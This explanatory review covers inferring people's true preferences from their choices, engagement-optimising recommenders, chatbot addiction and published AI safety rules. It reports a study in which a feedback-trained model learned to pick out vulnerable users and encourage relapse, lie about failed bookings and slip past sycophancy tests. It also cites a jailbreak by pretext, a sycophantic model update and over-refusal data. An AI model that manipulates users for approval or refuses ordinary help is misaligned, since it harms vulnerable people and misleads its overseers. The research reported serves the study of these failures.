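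One objection to these arguments is that they would also rule out physics. A "law" that merely lists everything that ever happens fits the evidence as well as any real law, yet physicists use simplicity with great success to reject such lists. Likewise, the sensible account of Bob could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate his complicated behaviour.

The objection weakens the claim that the sensible account is more complex than its rivals. It is less effective against the reversed account, which is close to the sensible one in length even if the sensible one is the simplest of all. Ambiguity also matters less in physics, where researchers can usually work with either of two theories that agree on every prediction. An assistant, however, keeps the reward function and tries to improve on the planner, so two accounts that agree about everything Bob will do can lead it to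 act in opposite ways.

### When the bias is known

Suppose a learning algorithm is told exactly how a smoker discounts the future, and that it should serve the smoker's long-run preferences. Skalse and Abate (2025) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* that the algorithm still generally can't infer enough from the smoker's behaviour to do so.

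The drink in the earlier example, which gives 6 units of pleasure now and 10 of misery later, is worth 1 unit to a hyperbolic discounter at the moment of choice. A harmless drink that gives 1 unit of pleasure is worth the same. If β is 1, the person accepts each drink 73% of the time, so their choices look identical. Without discounting, the first drink leaves them 4 units worse off and the second leaves them 1 unit better off.

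An observer could tell these two drinks apart by watching the same person decide a day in advance. But Skalse and Abate show that some ambiguity of this sort remains in nearly every environment, even with unlimited data. For any reward function, another produces the same behaviour but has a different best plan under exponential discounting, unless the two ways of discounting treat the first period of delay alike.

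The proof covers three kinds of planner, which Skalse and Abate illustrate with a gym. Joining is worth −1 now, exercising is worth −16 in the next period, and the resulting benefit is worth 30 in the period after that. At the start, a hyperbolic discounter values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After joining, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises, a naive person joins but doesn't exercise, and a sophisticated person never joins. The same goals therefore produce three different behaviours, and a membership list alone would not distinguish the resolute person from the naive one.

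The theorem allows any reward function, however strange, and assumes each episode ends after a limited number of steps. Evidence other than the person's choices can rule out many of the alternatives. Gruber and Kőszegi, for example, estimated the harm of smoking from figures on early death, not from what smokers bought. Evans and colleagues' algorithm could reach a conclusion about the cafe partly because it started with a limited range of possible utilities.

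The way a smoker makes choices can also change over time. Most research on inferring goals from imperfect choices assumes that it stays fixed, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes before considering a person who is still learning. Someone on their sixth attempt to quit may have the same goal as on their first but know much better which parties to avoid. An algorithm that assumes a fixed way of choosing could mistake that improvement for a growing dislike of cigarettes.

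### What statements, attempts and commitments add

Bob might also tell an assistant that he wants to stop. The algorithm could record this statement as one more action, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would then apply to it too. Caplan suggests that people express regret to avoid blame, which amounts to a planner that produces the words "I want to quit" from a strong liking for the drug. To treat the statement as evidence of a goal, an algorithm needs the normative assumption that people usually know their goals and report them sincerely. That assumption should not extend to people's forecasts of their own behaviour, since the smokers in Chaloupka and colleagues' study badly overestimated how often they would abstain.

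Attempts to quit are actions, so an algorithm can count them directly. If someone throws away a full packet on Monday and buys another on Tuesday, an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality gives the two acts equal weight. If the person buys packets more often than they throw them away, it infers that they prefer to smoke. To give more weight to throwing the packet away, the algorithm has to assume that an act aimed at changing one's own later behaviour reveals a standing goal, meaning an aim that the person has stated or acted on over time. This assumption seems reasonable for most smokers, but it would be wrong for someone who threw the packet away to end an argument with their spouse.

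When someone pays for a commitment that limits their options, an algorithm that assumes a noisily rational planner must treat the payment as an error. If the chance of that error is 20%, the chance of making it three times in a row is 0.8%. Repeated choices like those of the Chennai drivers are therefore strong evidence against this planner. They don't establish which planner should replace it, and they don't help with someone like Bob, who may never have made a commitment.

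Another source of evidence is the planner itself, the procedure in a person's head that chooses her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations. Someone who could read her planner and tell what its parts stood for would know which was true.

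Bernheim and Rangel use research on dopamine to try to infer a procedure of this kind. A gap between the pleasure the brain forecasts and the pleasure it then experiences is evidence about the planner that a list of purchases does not contain. Calling that gap an error requires a weaker normative assumption than trusting Bob's calm self on everything.

Inferring Bob's goals correctly would not settle how a machine should treat him. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine built to serve an irrational person's goals as well as possible would have a reason to take control from them. If Bob also values running his own life, the reward function has to include that value, and his cigarette purchases are unlikely to reveal it.

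### Can language models supply the assumptions?

People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. An IRL algorithm that sees only actions cannot get these assumptions from its data, but language models learn from text in which people constantly express them, in novels and advice columns as well as in textbooks on addiction. Given Bob's story, a language model can therefore probably produce the usual verdict on him without anyone writing down a theory of craving.

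However, the verdict may be wrong for Bob. The same body of text contains both Caplan's view of drinkers and Scott Alexander's reply to it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. A model that learns from such judgements may also learn their instability. It also learns what people in general think about smokers, and Bob could be an exception.

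*Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) examines whether a language model can learn a person's preferences from their choices and then make suitable recommendations in new situations, which matters for products that advise people on investments or insurance. But the study adopts the standard view that choices reveal preferences. It judges recommendations by whether they fit the preferences behind the person's choices, so a model could get a perfect score for recommending cigarettes to Jack.

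A more relevant test would recruit people whose choices conflict with their standing goals. A model would infer what they wanted from their purchases and messages, and researchers would compare its inferences with what the same people endorsed some months later. Treating those later endorsements as correct would still require a normative assumption.

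## Systems trained on what people click, use and approve

Online platforms infer what people want from what they do, and use this to choose what to show them next. A video service can count minutes watched, and a chatbot developer can count thumbs-up ratings. Neither count distinguishes time people are glad they spent from time they regret.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps, and the host refills it, assuming the guest loves crisps. The guest may have been hoping that somebody would move the bowl. Refilling it would probably have been right if it had held salad.

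### When longer sessions mean less happy users

To separate this mistake from the profit motive, Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a platform whose only aim is its users' welfare. It can observe how long people stay but not how much they benefit. Each user has an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2, as in Peysakhovich's model. Whenever an item appeals to system 1, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account what system 1 will do.

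An item is worth v on average to system 2 while system 2 is still interested. Viewing it means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, q is the chance that system 2 is still interested. The chance that an item appeals to system 1 is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

An average session starts with 1/(1 − q) items that system 2 wants, each bringing a net gain of v − W. System 1 then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, each a loss of W. Therefore

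average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. With v = 2 and W = 1, the model gives these results:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds system 2's interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
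| Slightly more moreish again | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Users whose sessions last ten items may therefore be delighted or gain nothing, and a platform that sees only session length can't tell which. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can vary only moreishness, the content that maximises session length leaves the user with no benefit. Raising p lengthens sessions as long as the user keeps coming back, so the platform raises it until the user is about to leave. If it raises p further, the user abruptly quits altogether, even though every earlier increase had lengthened sessions.

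Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that appeals to system 1 may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v = 2 + 0.8p. The benefit then grows from 5 to 6 as p rises from 0 to 0.5, but falls to zero at a p of about 0.9, where sessions are longest. The platform should stop at 0.5, but it can't identify that point from session lengths.

Zero is also a best case for the user, because the model assumes that people accurately predict how much a visit will benefit them. Someone who believes p is 0.8 when it is really 0.9 expects to gain 1 from each visit but loses 4 on average. The smokers in Chaloupka and colleagues' study misjudged themselves in this direction. Such a user wouldn't quit, so the platform wouldn't get even that late warning.

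Kleinberg and colleagues describe overconsumption more than addiction. Their model omits the effect of past use on the value of present use, which Becker and Murphy's model includes. They also share Peysakhovich's normative assumption that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones.

### Teaching the algorithm by refusing

A user who notices the problem can try to correct the algorithm by declining its recommendations. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses when this is worth the effort. In the model, the user's system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation, system 1 determines how long the engagement lasts, and the algorithm's objective is to maximise total engagement.

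For example, a person may want calm music while working but also be a fan of a singer, X, whose songs distract them. They listen for a long time whenever X comes on, which gives the service a reason to keep playing X. The listener can signal that they want calm music by refusing X's songs, but they lose some enjoyment each time because X is still better than nothing.

Let calm music be worth c and X's music x, and let γ be the weight that the listener gives to the next recommendation relative to the present one. Always accepting X is worth x/(1 − γ). Refusing X once yields nothing now but brings calm music from then on, which is worth γc/(1 − γ). Refusing is therefore better if γ > x/c, or equivalently if

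1/(1 − γ) > c/(c − x)

The left side is the listener's horizon, roughly the number of recommendations they take into account. If calm music is worth 10 and X is worth 8, the horizon must be longer than 5. If X is worth 9, it must be longer than 10. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts X every time, and the algorithm never learns that they wanted something else. This condition applies when enough people prefer X to make it the default. If enough listeners want calm music, a person can steer the service with a shorter horizon.

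A button for showing disinterest makes it easier for the listener to steer the system, even if clicking it is a slight nuisance, because the listener can send the signal and still enjoy X some of the time. If X's music holds their attention for twice as long as calm music and each click lowers the listener's payoff by 1, the required horizon in the first example falls from 5 to 3.5.

The model assumes that people know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm understands their strategies. Even under these assumptions, the burden falls on the people least able to bear it, because someone with a strong present bias has a short horizon almost by definition. A person trying to stop gambling, for example, would have to turn down tempting offers that the service had learned to make from their past bets.

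### Knowing where people are weak

Another remedy is to give the algorithm a model of people's biases, as Evans and colleagues did for donuts, so that it can discount behaviour caused by those biases. Gorman and Armstrong warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) that an algorithm can also use this knowledge to exploit people.

They simulated a recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and earns a reward only if the user watches to the end. Five numbers describe how well a video suits the user's preferences, such as their taste in stories. Another five describe how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, match the user's weaknesses. If R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and T is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses, then

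chance of watching to the end = e^(−R² − T²)

value to the user = 10 − 100R²

where doing something else has a value of zero. Tricks increase the chance of watching but add nothing to the value. For example, a video with R² = 0.05 and T² = 0.5 has a 58% chance and is worth 5 to the user. One with R² = 0.15 and T² = 0.1 has a 78% chance and is worth −5, and the recommender picks it.

Gorman and Armstrong tested video recommenders on 150 simulated users. With a recommender that had information about both their preferences and their weaknesses, users finished about 77% of videos, and the average value to them was −2.4. With one that chose whatever they would most enjoy, they finished only 46%, but the value was about +3. The study also compared a recommender that started with information only about preferences and one that started with information only about weaknesses. They were equally good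 at getting users to watch, but the second did more harm at first.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that learning people's values directly is safer for a system than learning their biases and deducing their values from behaviour. This advice is hard to follow, since Armstrong's work with Mindermann implies that behaviour reveals values only with some assumption about biases. In the simulation, the recommender that began by knowing only people's preferences learned their weaknesses from what they watched, and its recommendations got worse for them. Only the recommender with a different objective left users better off, so the objective seems to matter more than what the system knows. A betting company that can tell when a customer is most tempted, for example, could use that knowledge to send an offer or to block one.

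*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes one such objective for apps that suggest places to go. The app suggests an outing only if the outing is likely enough to be worth the journey. A betting app could follow the same rule, but it would need to estimate what a bet is worth to the customer from something other than the customer's betting.

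### Trained for a thumbs-up

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. Because people give these ratings deliberately, they seem a better guide to what people want than clicks or time spent. But people usually rate an answer within moments of receiving it, before they have lived with the consequences of following it.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues took a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training and trained it further on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In each round, they reinforced the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and discouraged the lowest-rated sixteenth.

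In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to drink, smoke, gamble or take drugs, and rated it highly if it supported them in giving in. Within a few rounds of training, the model went from answering responsibly almost every time to encouraging them. When a fictional pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets asked about taking medicine from work to sell, the trained model praised the plan and gave advice on not getting caught.

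Not everyone would realistically reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues also ran a version in which most users gave high ratings only to good advice. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users and encourage them, while answering everyone else properly. Their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target users by their favourite colour when nothing else in the profiles distinguished the two groups.

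The best-known case is Pedro, a fictional man recovering from drug addiction. The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025) reports that he asked a chatbot whether he should take methamphetamine to stay alert at work, and it told him, "you need a small hit of meth to get through this week". Micah Carroll, who co-led the research, said in comments reposted on Slashdot that the model gave this advice only when its stored notes showed that Pedro depended on its guidance. The training rewarded the model for serving Pedro's immediate wish, and his long-term goal of recovery had no effect on the score.

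In other conversations, users were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. It learned this because Williams and colleagues had designed the users to enjoy going ahead and then give higher ratings. They admit that this is unrealistic, but it shows how a system can earn approval by changing what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems inevitably shape preferences in this way, so developers should study how people's preferences change over time as well as whether a system satisfies them. Parfit's addictive drug is an extreme version of this problem.

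The fixes that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Adding safety examples made little difference, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. When falsely claiming that a failed booking had succeeded no longer worked, for instance, a chatbot learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and abusive language often failed to flag the manipulative models.

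The researchers designed the users to reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how many real people would, and a real person in Pedro's position might have been appalled by it. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year which found that training models on human ratings can lead them to mislead the raters about factual questions and computer code.

By 2025 Carroll was saying that training on users' feedback had become common among major AI companies sooner than he had expected. That April, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's main model because it flattered users excessively. The company later said that adding a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the model's protection against flattery. This is evidence of the general problem with training on users' approval, but not of a model singling out vulnerable people. Carroll worries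 that such targeting would be hard for anyone outside the companies to detect, because most users would see only reasonable answers.

### Can people be addicted to chatbots?

Some people say they are already addicted to chatbots. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about such experiences and found three patterns: escaping into role-play, treating the chatbot as a friend or partner, and endlessly asking it questions. They think chatbots are compelling because people can get exactly what they want with hardly any effort.

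UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), an article from the researchers' university, describes people who became anxious when they tried to stop and whose work, studies or relationships suffered. One person repeatedly deleted the app and downloaded it again. Character.AI made leaving harder by warning people who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

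Different things helped people stop, depending on why they had used the chatbot. Some replaced it with writing, drawing or games, while those who had become attached to a chatbot benefited most from building relationships with people. This fits Hogarth's and Pickard's view that addictive behaviour often serves a purpose.

Shen and colleagues found posts by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so they can't say how common these experiences are. No clinician examined the people who wrote the posts. But people's failed attempts to stop challenge revealed preference even without a diagnosis.

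Researchers still disagree about whether such use should be called "addiction". *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025) points out that researchers had already produced at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all based on the criteria for substance use disorders. Such questionnaires can make any intensive user look somewhat addicted. The paper argues that the label requires convincing evidence of harm and impaired control, and that existing research did not provide it.

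Reviews from 2026 are also cautious. Dagnino, Fante and Passarelli (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, call the field fragmented and ask for more experiments and studies that follow people over time. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reviews possible causes of compulsive use without treating it as an established diagnosis. Studies have linked high scores for dependence on chatbots to procrastination and poorer well-being, but *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* notes that these studies measured dependence and the other factors at the same time. The link may therefore arise because people who feel bad use chatbots more.

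On the other side, Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue that behavioural addiction is a useful framework. They describe a 30-year-old software developer who turned to a chatbot for comfort when her marriage was in difficulty. Her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night, and she came to believe that her husband was secretly writing the replies. She recovered over several weeks with antipsychotic medication, therapy, more sleep and less use of the chatbot. Treuer and Incze accept that her illness may have caused the heavy use rather than the reverse. Early on, she had said that the chatbot improved her mood and made her feel understood, so she would probably have rated it highly when her problems were beginning.

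### Two weeks without AI assistants

An experiment can separate cause from effect by taking the product away. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They asked a randomly chosen group to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

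Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported, and they spent no less time working. Their mood and broader psychological well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. These effects are small. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), but the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this.

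The experiment is evidence about ordinary use and welfare rather than addiction. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI assistants for $40 a week, which probably kept out the people who would have found it hardest to stop. Participants who used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from the break, but those with older accounts did.

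Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI, such as recipes or ideas for work. Asking a chatbot may be the easiest choice each time, and the person may be quite happy with it, but over a year those choices could add up to much less contact with other people. This could happen without any craving or weakness of will. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that people who are not addicted to anything can show a milder version of the pattern Heyman saw in addiction.

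In the later survey, the two-week group reported less AI use than the one-day group. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. A developer with only those records would have seen little sign that the break had any effect.

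## What assistants are told to do, and how they behave

In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot trained on ratings learned to encourage Pedro's relapse. Developers also write rules for how their models should behave, publish them and use them in training. OpenAI has a Model Spec for the models behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. Both companies tell their models to look beyond a person's literal request to what the person cares about, and warn them against making the person's decisions.

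### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't apply. OpenAI treats an instruction as usually the clearest signal of what someone values, which resembles the modest claim that choice is evidence of preference.

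In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the central passage. OpenAI warns against models that follow instructions only literally or aim for immediate approval, and equally against models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. Instead, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. For example, it can tell someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually think as "a decision the user has already made". Harsanyi's informed preference depends on much the same considerations, but OpenAI's models may only raise them with the user, not act on them.

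In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model should ask one simple question and place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should not ask, because the instruction wasn't meant to prevent that kind of order. Mowshowitz explains that if the user says at the outset that they want the cake despite the earlier instruction, the model should order it, since a later instruction overrides an earlier one from the same person. He would like users to be able to give instructions that are harder for them to override later.

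This commitment is much weaker than the ones in the Philippines and Chennai, because a person loses nothing by breaking it. It guards against orders placed without thinking, but it would do little for a present-biased drinker who remembers the resolution and wants an exception tonight.

A model can respect a person's standing goal only if it has information about that goal. OpenAI therefore added guidance on using past conversations and stored memories. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example in which a model comparing job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets the person correct it. Clubic describes another example, in which a user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking. The model writes a birthday invitation to ramen and mini-golf without mentioning his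 sobriety, which protects his privacy, and the plan suits his goal.

Mowshowitz describes a case in which a model ordering pad thai finds an old email where the user told a restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to raise the allergy with the user before ordering, rather than ignore the email or send the restaurant a note without telling the user. If a model ordering wine found an email about the user's recovery, the same approach would suggest a tactful question. Unlike most people with an allergy, though, the user might find the question humiliating.

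### Rules on self-harm, dependence and teenagers

The sweets rule would be a poor guide in a suicidal crisis, and OpenAI does not want its models to simply follow the user's latest instruction when self-harm is involved. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models never to encourage or enable self-harm. They should respond with empathy, offer crisis resources and encourage the person to seek help, without changing the subject or refusing to engage.

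That edition also barred models from relationships that undermine a user's capacity or desire for human company. If someone felt like cutting off all their friends, the model was supposed to acknowledge their frustration and suggest talking to a friend or someone else they trusted. If someone asked whether to leave a partner, it was supposed to help them think it through but leave the decision to them. OpenAI set both rules at the highest level of authority, so neither users nor businesses building on its models could switch them off.

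OpenAI tells its models to take extra care with teenagers on self-harm and suicide, dangerous substances, body image and disordered eating, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. It also says models should not treat teenagers as adults. A model could therefore respond differently to a 15-year-old who asks to keep a relapse private than to an adult who asks the same thing.

### Claude's constitution

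*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can just write it. If the person has said that they want to improve their skills, doing all the work for them may be a disservice. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give that support and also show some concern for whether they have other people to turn to.

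Claude's constitution (Askell et al.) says that when someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. It also describes enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. These principles all support giving a cocktail recipe to a user who simply asks for one, but they conflict if the user announced a week earlier that they had quit drinking. The constitution gives no formula for resolving this conflict. This is partly deliberate, because Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons and rely on the model's judgement.

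Users can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk. This makes sense for someone who already has a therapist and is tired of hearing about therapy. It is less clear whether a third relapse in a month is a sign of risk. Businesses can adapt Claude to their own products, but it should still point people to emergency services when a life is in danger.

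Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app are instead a short list of outputs to avoid. It includes instructions for suicide and other self-harm (which for Google includes eating disorders) and for buying illegal drugs. Such a list works when the content itself is dangerous, but it is not much help when Jack, who is trying to quit smoking, asks which shops near him are still open.

### Four difficult requests

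The table applies OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules to four requests. Except for self-harm, the entries are inferences from general principles or from neighbouring examples.

| The user asks for | OpenAI | Anthropic | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whisky delivery, after asking for help to stay sober | Ask once, then order if the user confirms | Weigh welfare against autonomy, leaning towards autonomy | What to do if the exception happens every night |
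| Betting tips, after mentioning a gambling problem | Raise the earlier disclosure and help the user reflect | Avoid enabling an unhealthy pattern | Whether to refuse if the user insists |
| A very restrictive diet, after mentioning anorexia | Take account of the foreseeable harm | Consider the user's long-term welfare | What to do if the user endorses the goal when calm |
| A way to injure themselves | Don't help, but stay engaged and offer crisis resources | Don't help, and point to emergency services if life is at risk | How to help someone who has already rejected the usual resources |

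How much an assistant should resist the whisky entry depends on how it classifies a relapse. One question is enough if a relapse is like a lava cake, but OpenAI's second value might justify more resistance if it is a foreseeable harm. The sweets example doesn't settle where one category ends and the other begins. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

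Anthropic's usage policy is stricter about eating disorders than the constitution's general principles. It bans using Claude to promote self-harm, and counts disordered eating and compulsive exercise as self-harm. A person with anorexia who calmly endorses starving would therefore not get Claude's help with it, whichever account of their true preference is correct.

### What the law requires

Legislators have concentrated on suicide. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It exempts customer-service bots. Whether a general assistant qualifies is arguable, since many people use one for company but many more use it for practical tasks such as spreadsheets.

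California prohibits operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. At least every three hours, the operator must by default remind users it knows are minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

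From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That count will be hard to interpret, because an operator could raise it by showing a hotline number to everyone who mentions sadness, and a low count could mean either that few users were in danger or that the system failed to detect those who were.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to help. Chatbots must remind adults as well as minors every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Neither New York nor California requires a chatbot to do anything when a user discloses a drinking or gambling problem. An early draft of California's SB 243 would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines also use, but legislators removed that provision.

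### How often these conversations happen

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so this was roughly 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI estimated that the same percentage showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and the company warned that its estimates could change considerably as its methods improved.

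In June 2025, Anthropic reported on a broader category of use, finding that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involved emotional support, advice about personal life or companionship. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people, so their figures are not directly comparable. Neither set measures how many users disclosed an addiction.

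### Too cautious or too compliant

An assistant can fail a person at risk by giving them dangerous help or by refusing safe, ordinary help. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all would get a perfect score on a test that counts only dangerous answers.

A 2025 study by Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND looked for both errors. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide by how risky a direct answer would be. The researchers then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each. None of the chatbots directly answered any question in the highest-risk group, and ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered those in the lowest. Between these extremes, the chatbots did not reliably distinguish levels of risk.

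The assistants also differed in overall caution. Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, while Gemini's were about a tenth of ChatGPT's. Gemini often declined even to give national suicide statistics, which would frustrate a student and might alienate someone working up the courage to say more. These were 2024 versions, and each question was asked on its own, with no surrounding conversation.

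Testers posing as vulnerable people have found more harmful compliance. In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test in which its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers could often get the information by saying it was for a presentation. They also sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly to the underlying model and judged 53% of its 1,200 answers harmful. The group chose the prompts to expose failures, so the 53% figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary teenagers receive such answers.

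OpenAI's own tests from October 2025 also used deliberately difficult conversations. In more than 1,000 of them about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. Most real conversations are easier, so the remaining 9% doesn't apply to the 1.2 million people a week. The standard is also uncertain, because the clinicians who rated the answers agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

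### What happens in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned their intent, but could give an answer that broke the company's rules many messages later. Suicidal intent can rise and fall within hours, so a person's most dangerous message may come long after the first worrying one.

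Anthropic published figures in December 2025 that show the size of the problem. They give the percentage of appropriate responses from Claude models in three tests. The first used single messages that clearly indicated risk, the second used simulated conversations with several turns, and the third used real conversations that users had shared with the company. In the third test, a new model had to take over partway through a conversation that an older one had sometimes handled badly.

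| Model | Single messages | Simulated conversations | Taking over a real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 70% |

The models perform almost identically on single messages but differ clearly on the longer tests, where newer models do much better. Part of the drop from the first column to the second occurs because more messages give a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that handles each message properly 98.6% of the time, with independent errors, has only an 86% chance of getting through 11 messages without a mistake. The last test is also harder because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said already.

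Anthropic also measured how often the models refused harmless requests on these subjects. Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of these requests and Sonnet 4.5 refused none, so their good scores did not come from refusing to discuss the subjects.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the newer ones may do better. But a model that fails only a small minority of users, like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment, could still have a very high average score. A test in which every simulated user had the same temperament would miss those failures.

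### Telling a chatbot about an addiction

The safety results that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2025 covered suicide and self-harm but not drinking or gambling. In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues asked ChatGPT 23 health questions, 14 of them requests for help with an addiction. Nearly all the answers agreed with the evidence on treatment, but only two of the 14 addiction answers referred the person to a specific service. That model is long out of date, and each conversation ended after one answer, so the test did not cover people who go on to ask for something that conflicts with their wish to quit.

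In September 2025, CNET reporter Jon Reed asked ChatGPT and Gemini for advice on betting on American college football, then mentioned a history of problem gambling. The chatbots replied supportively, but when he asked for betting advice again in the same conversation, they gave it. When he started a new conversation by disclosing the gambling problem and then asked for tips, they declined.

The two conversations contained the same disclosure and ended with the same request, so the difference probably came from the earlier talk about betting. One researcher suggested to Reed that the repeated betting terms had outweighed the single mention of a problem. This was a reporter's informal trial, not a controlled experiment. Still, a person with a gambling problem seems more likely to talk about betting first and admit the problem later, and that was the order that led to the bad response.

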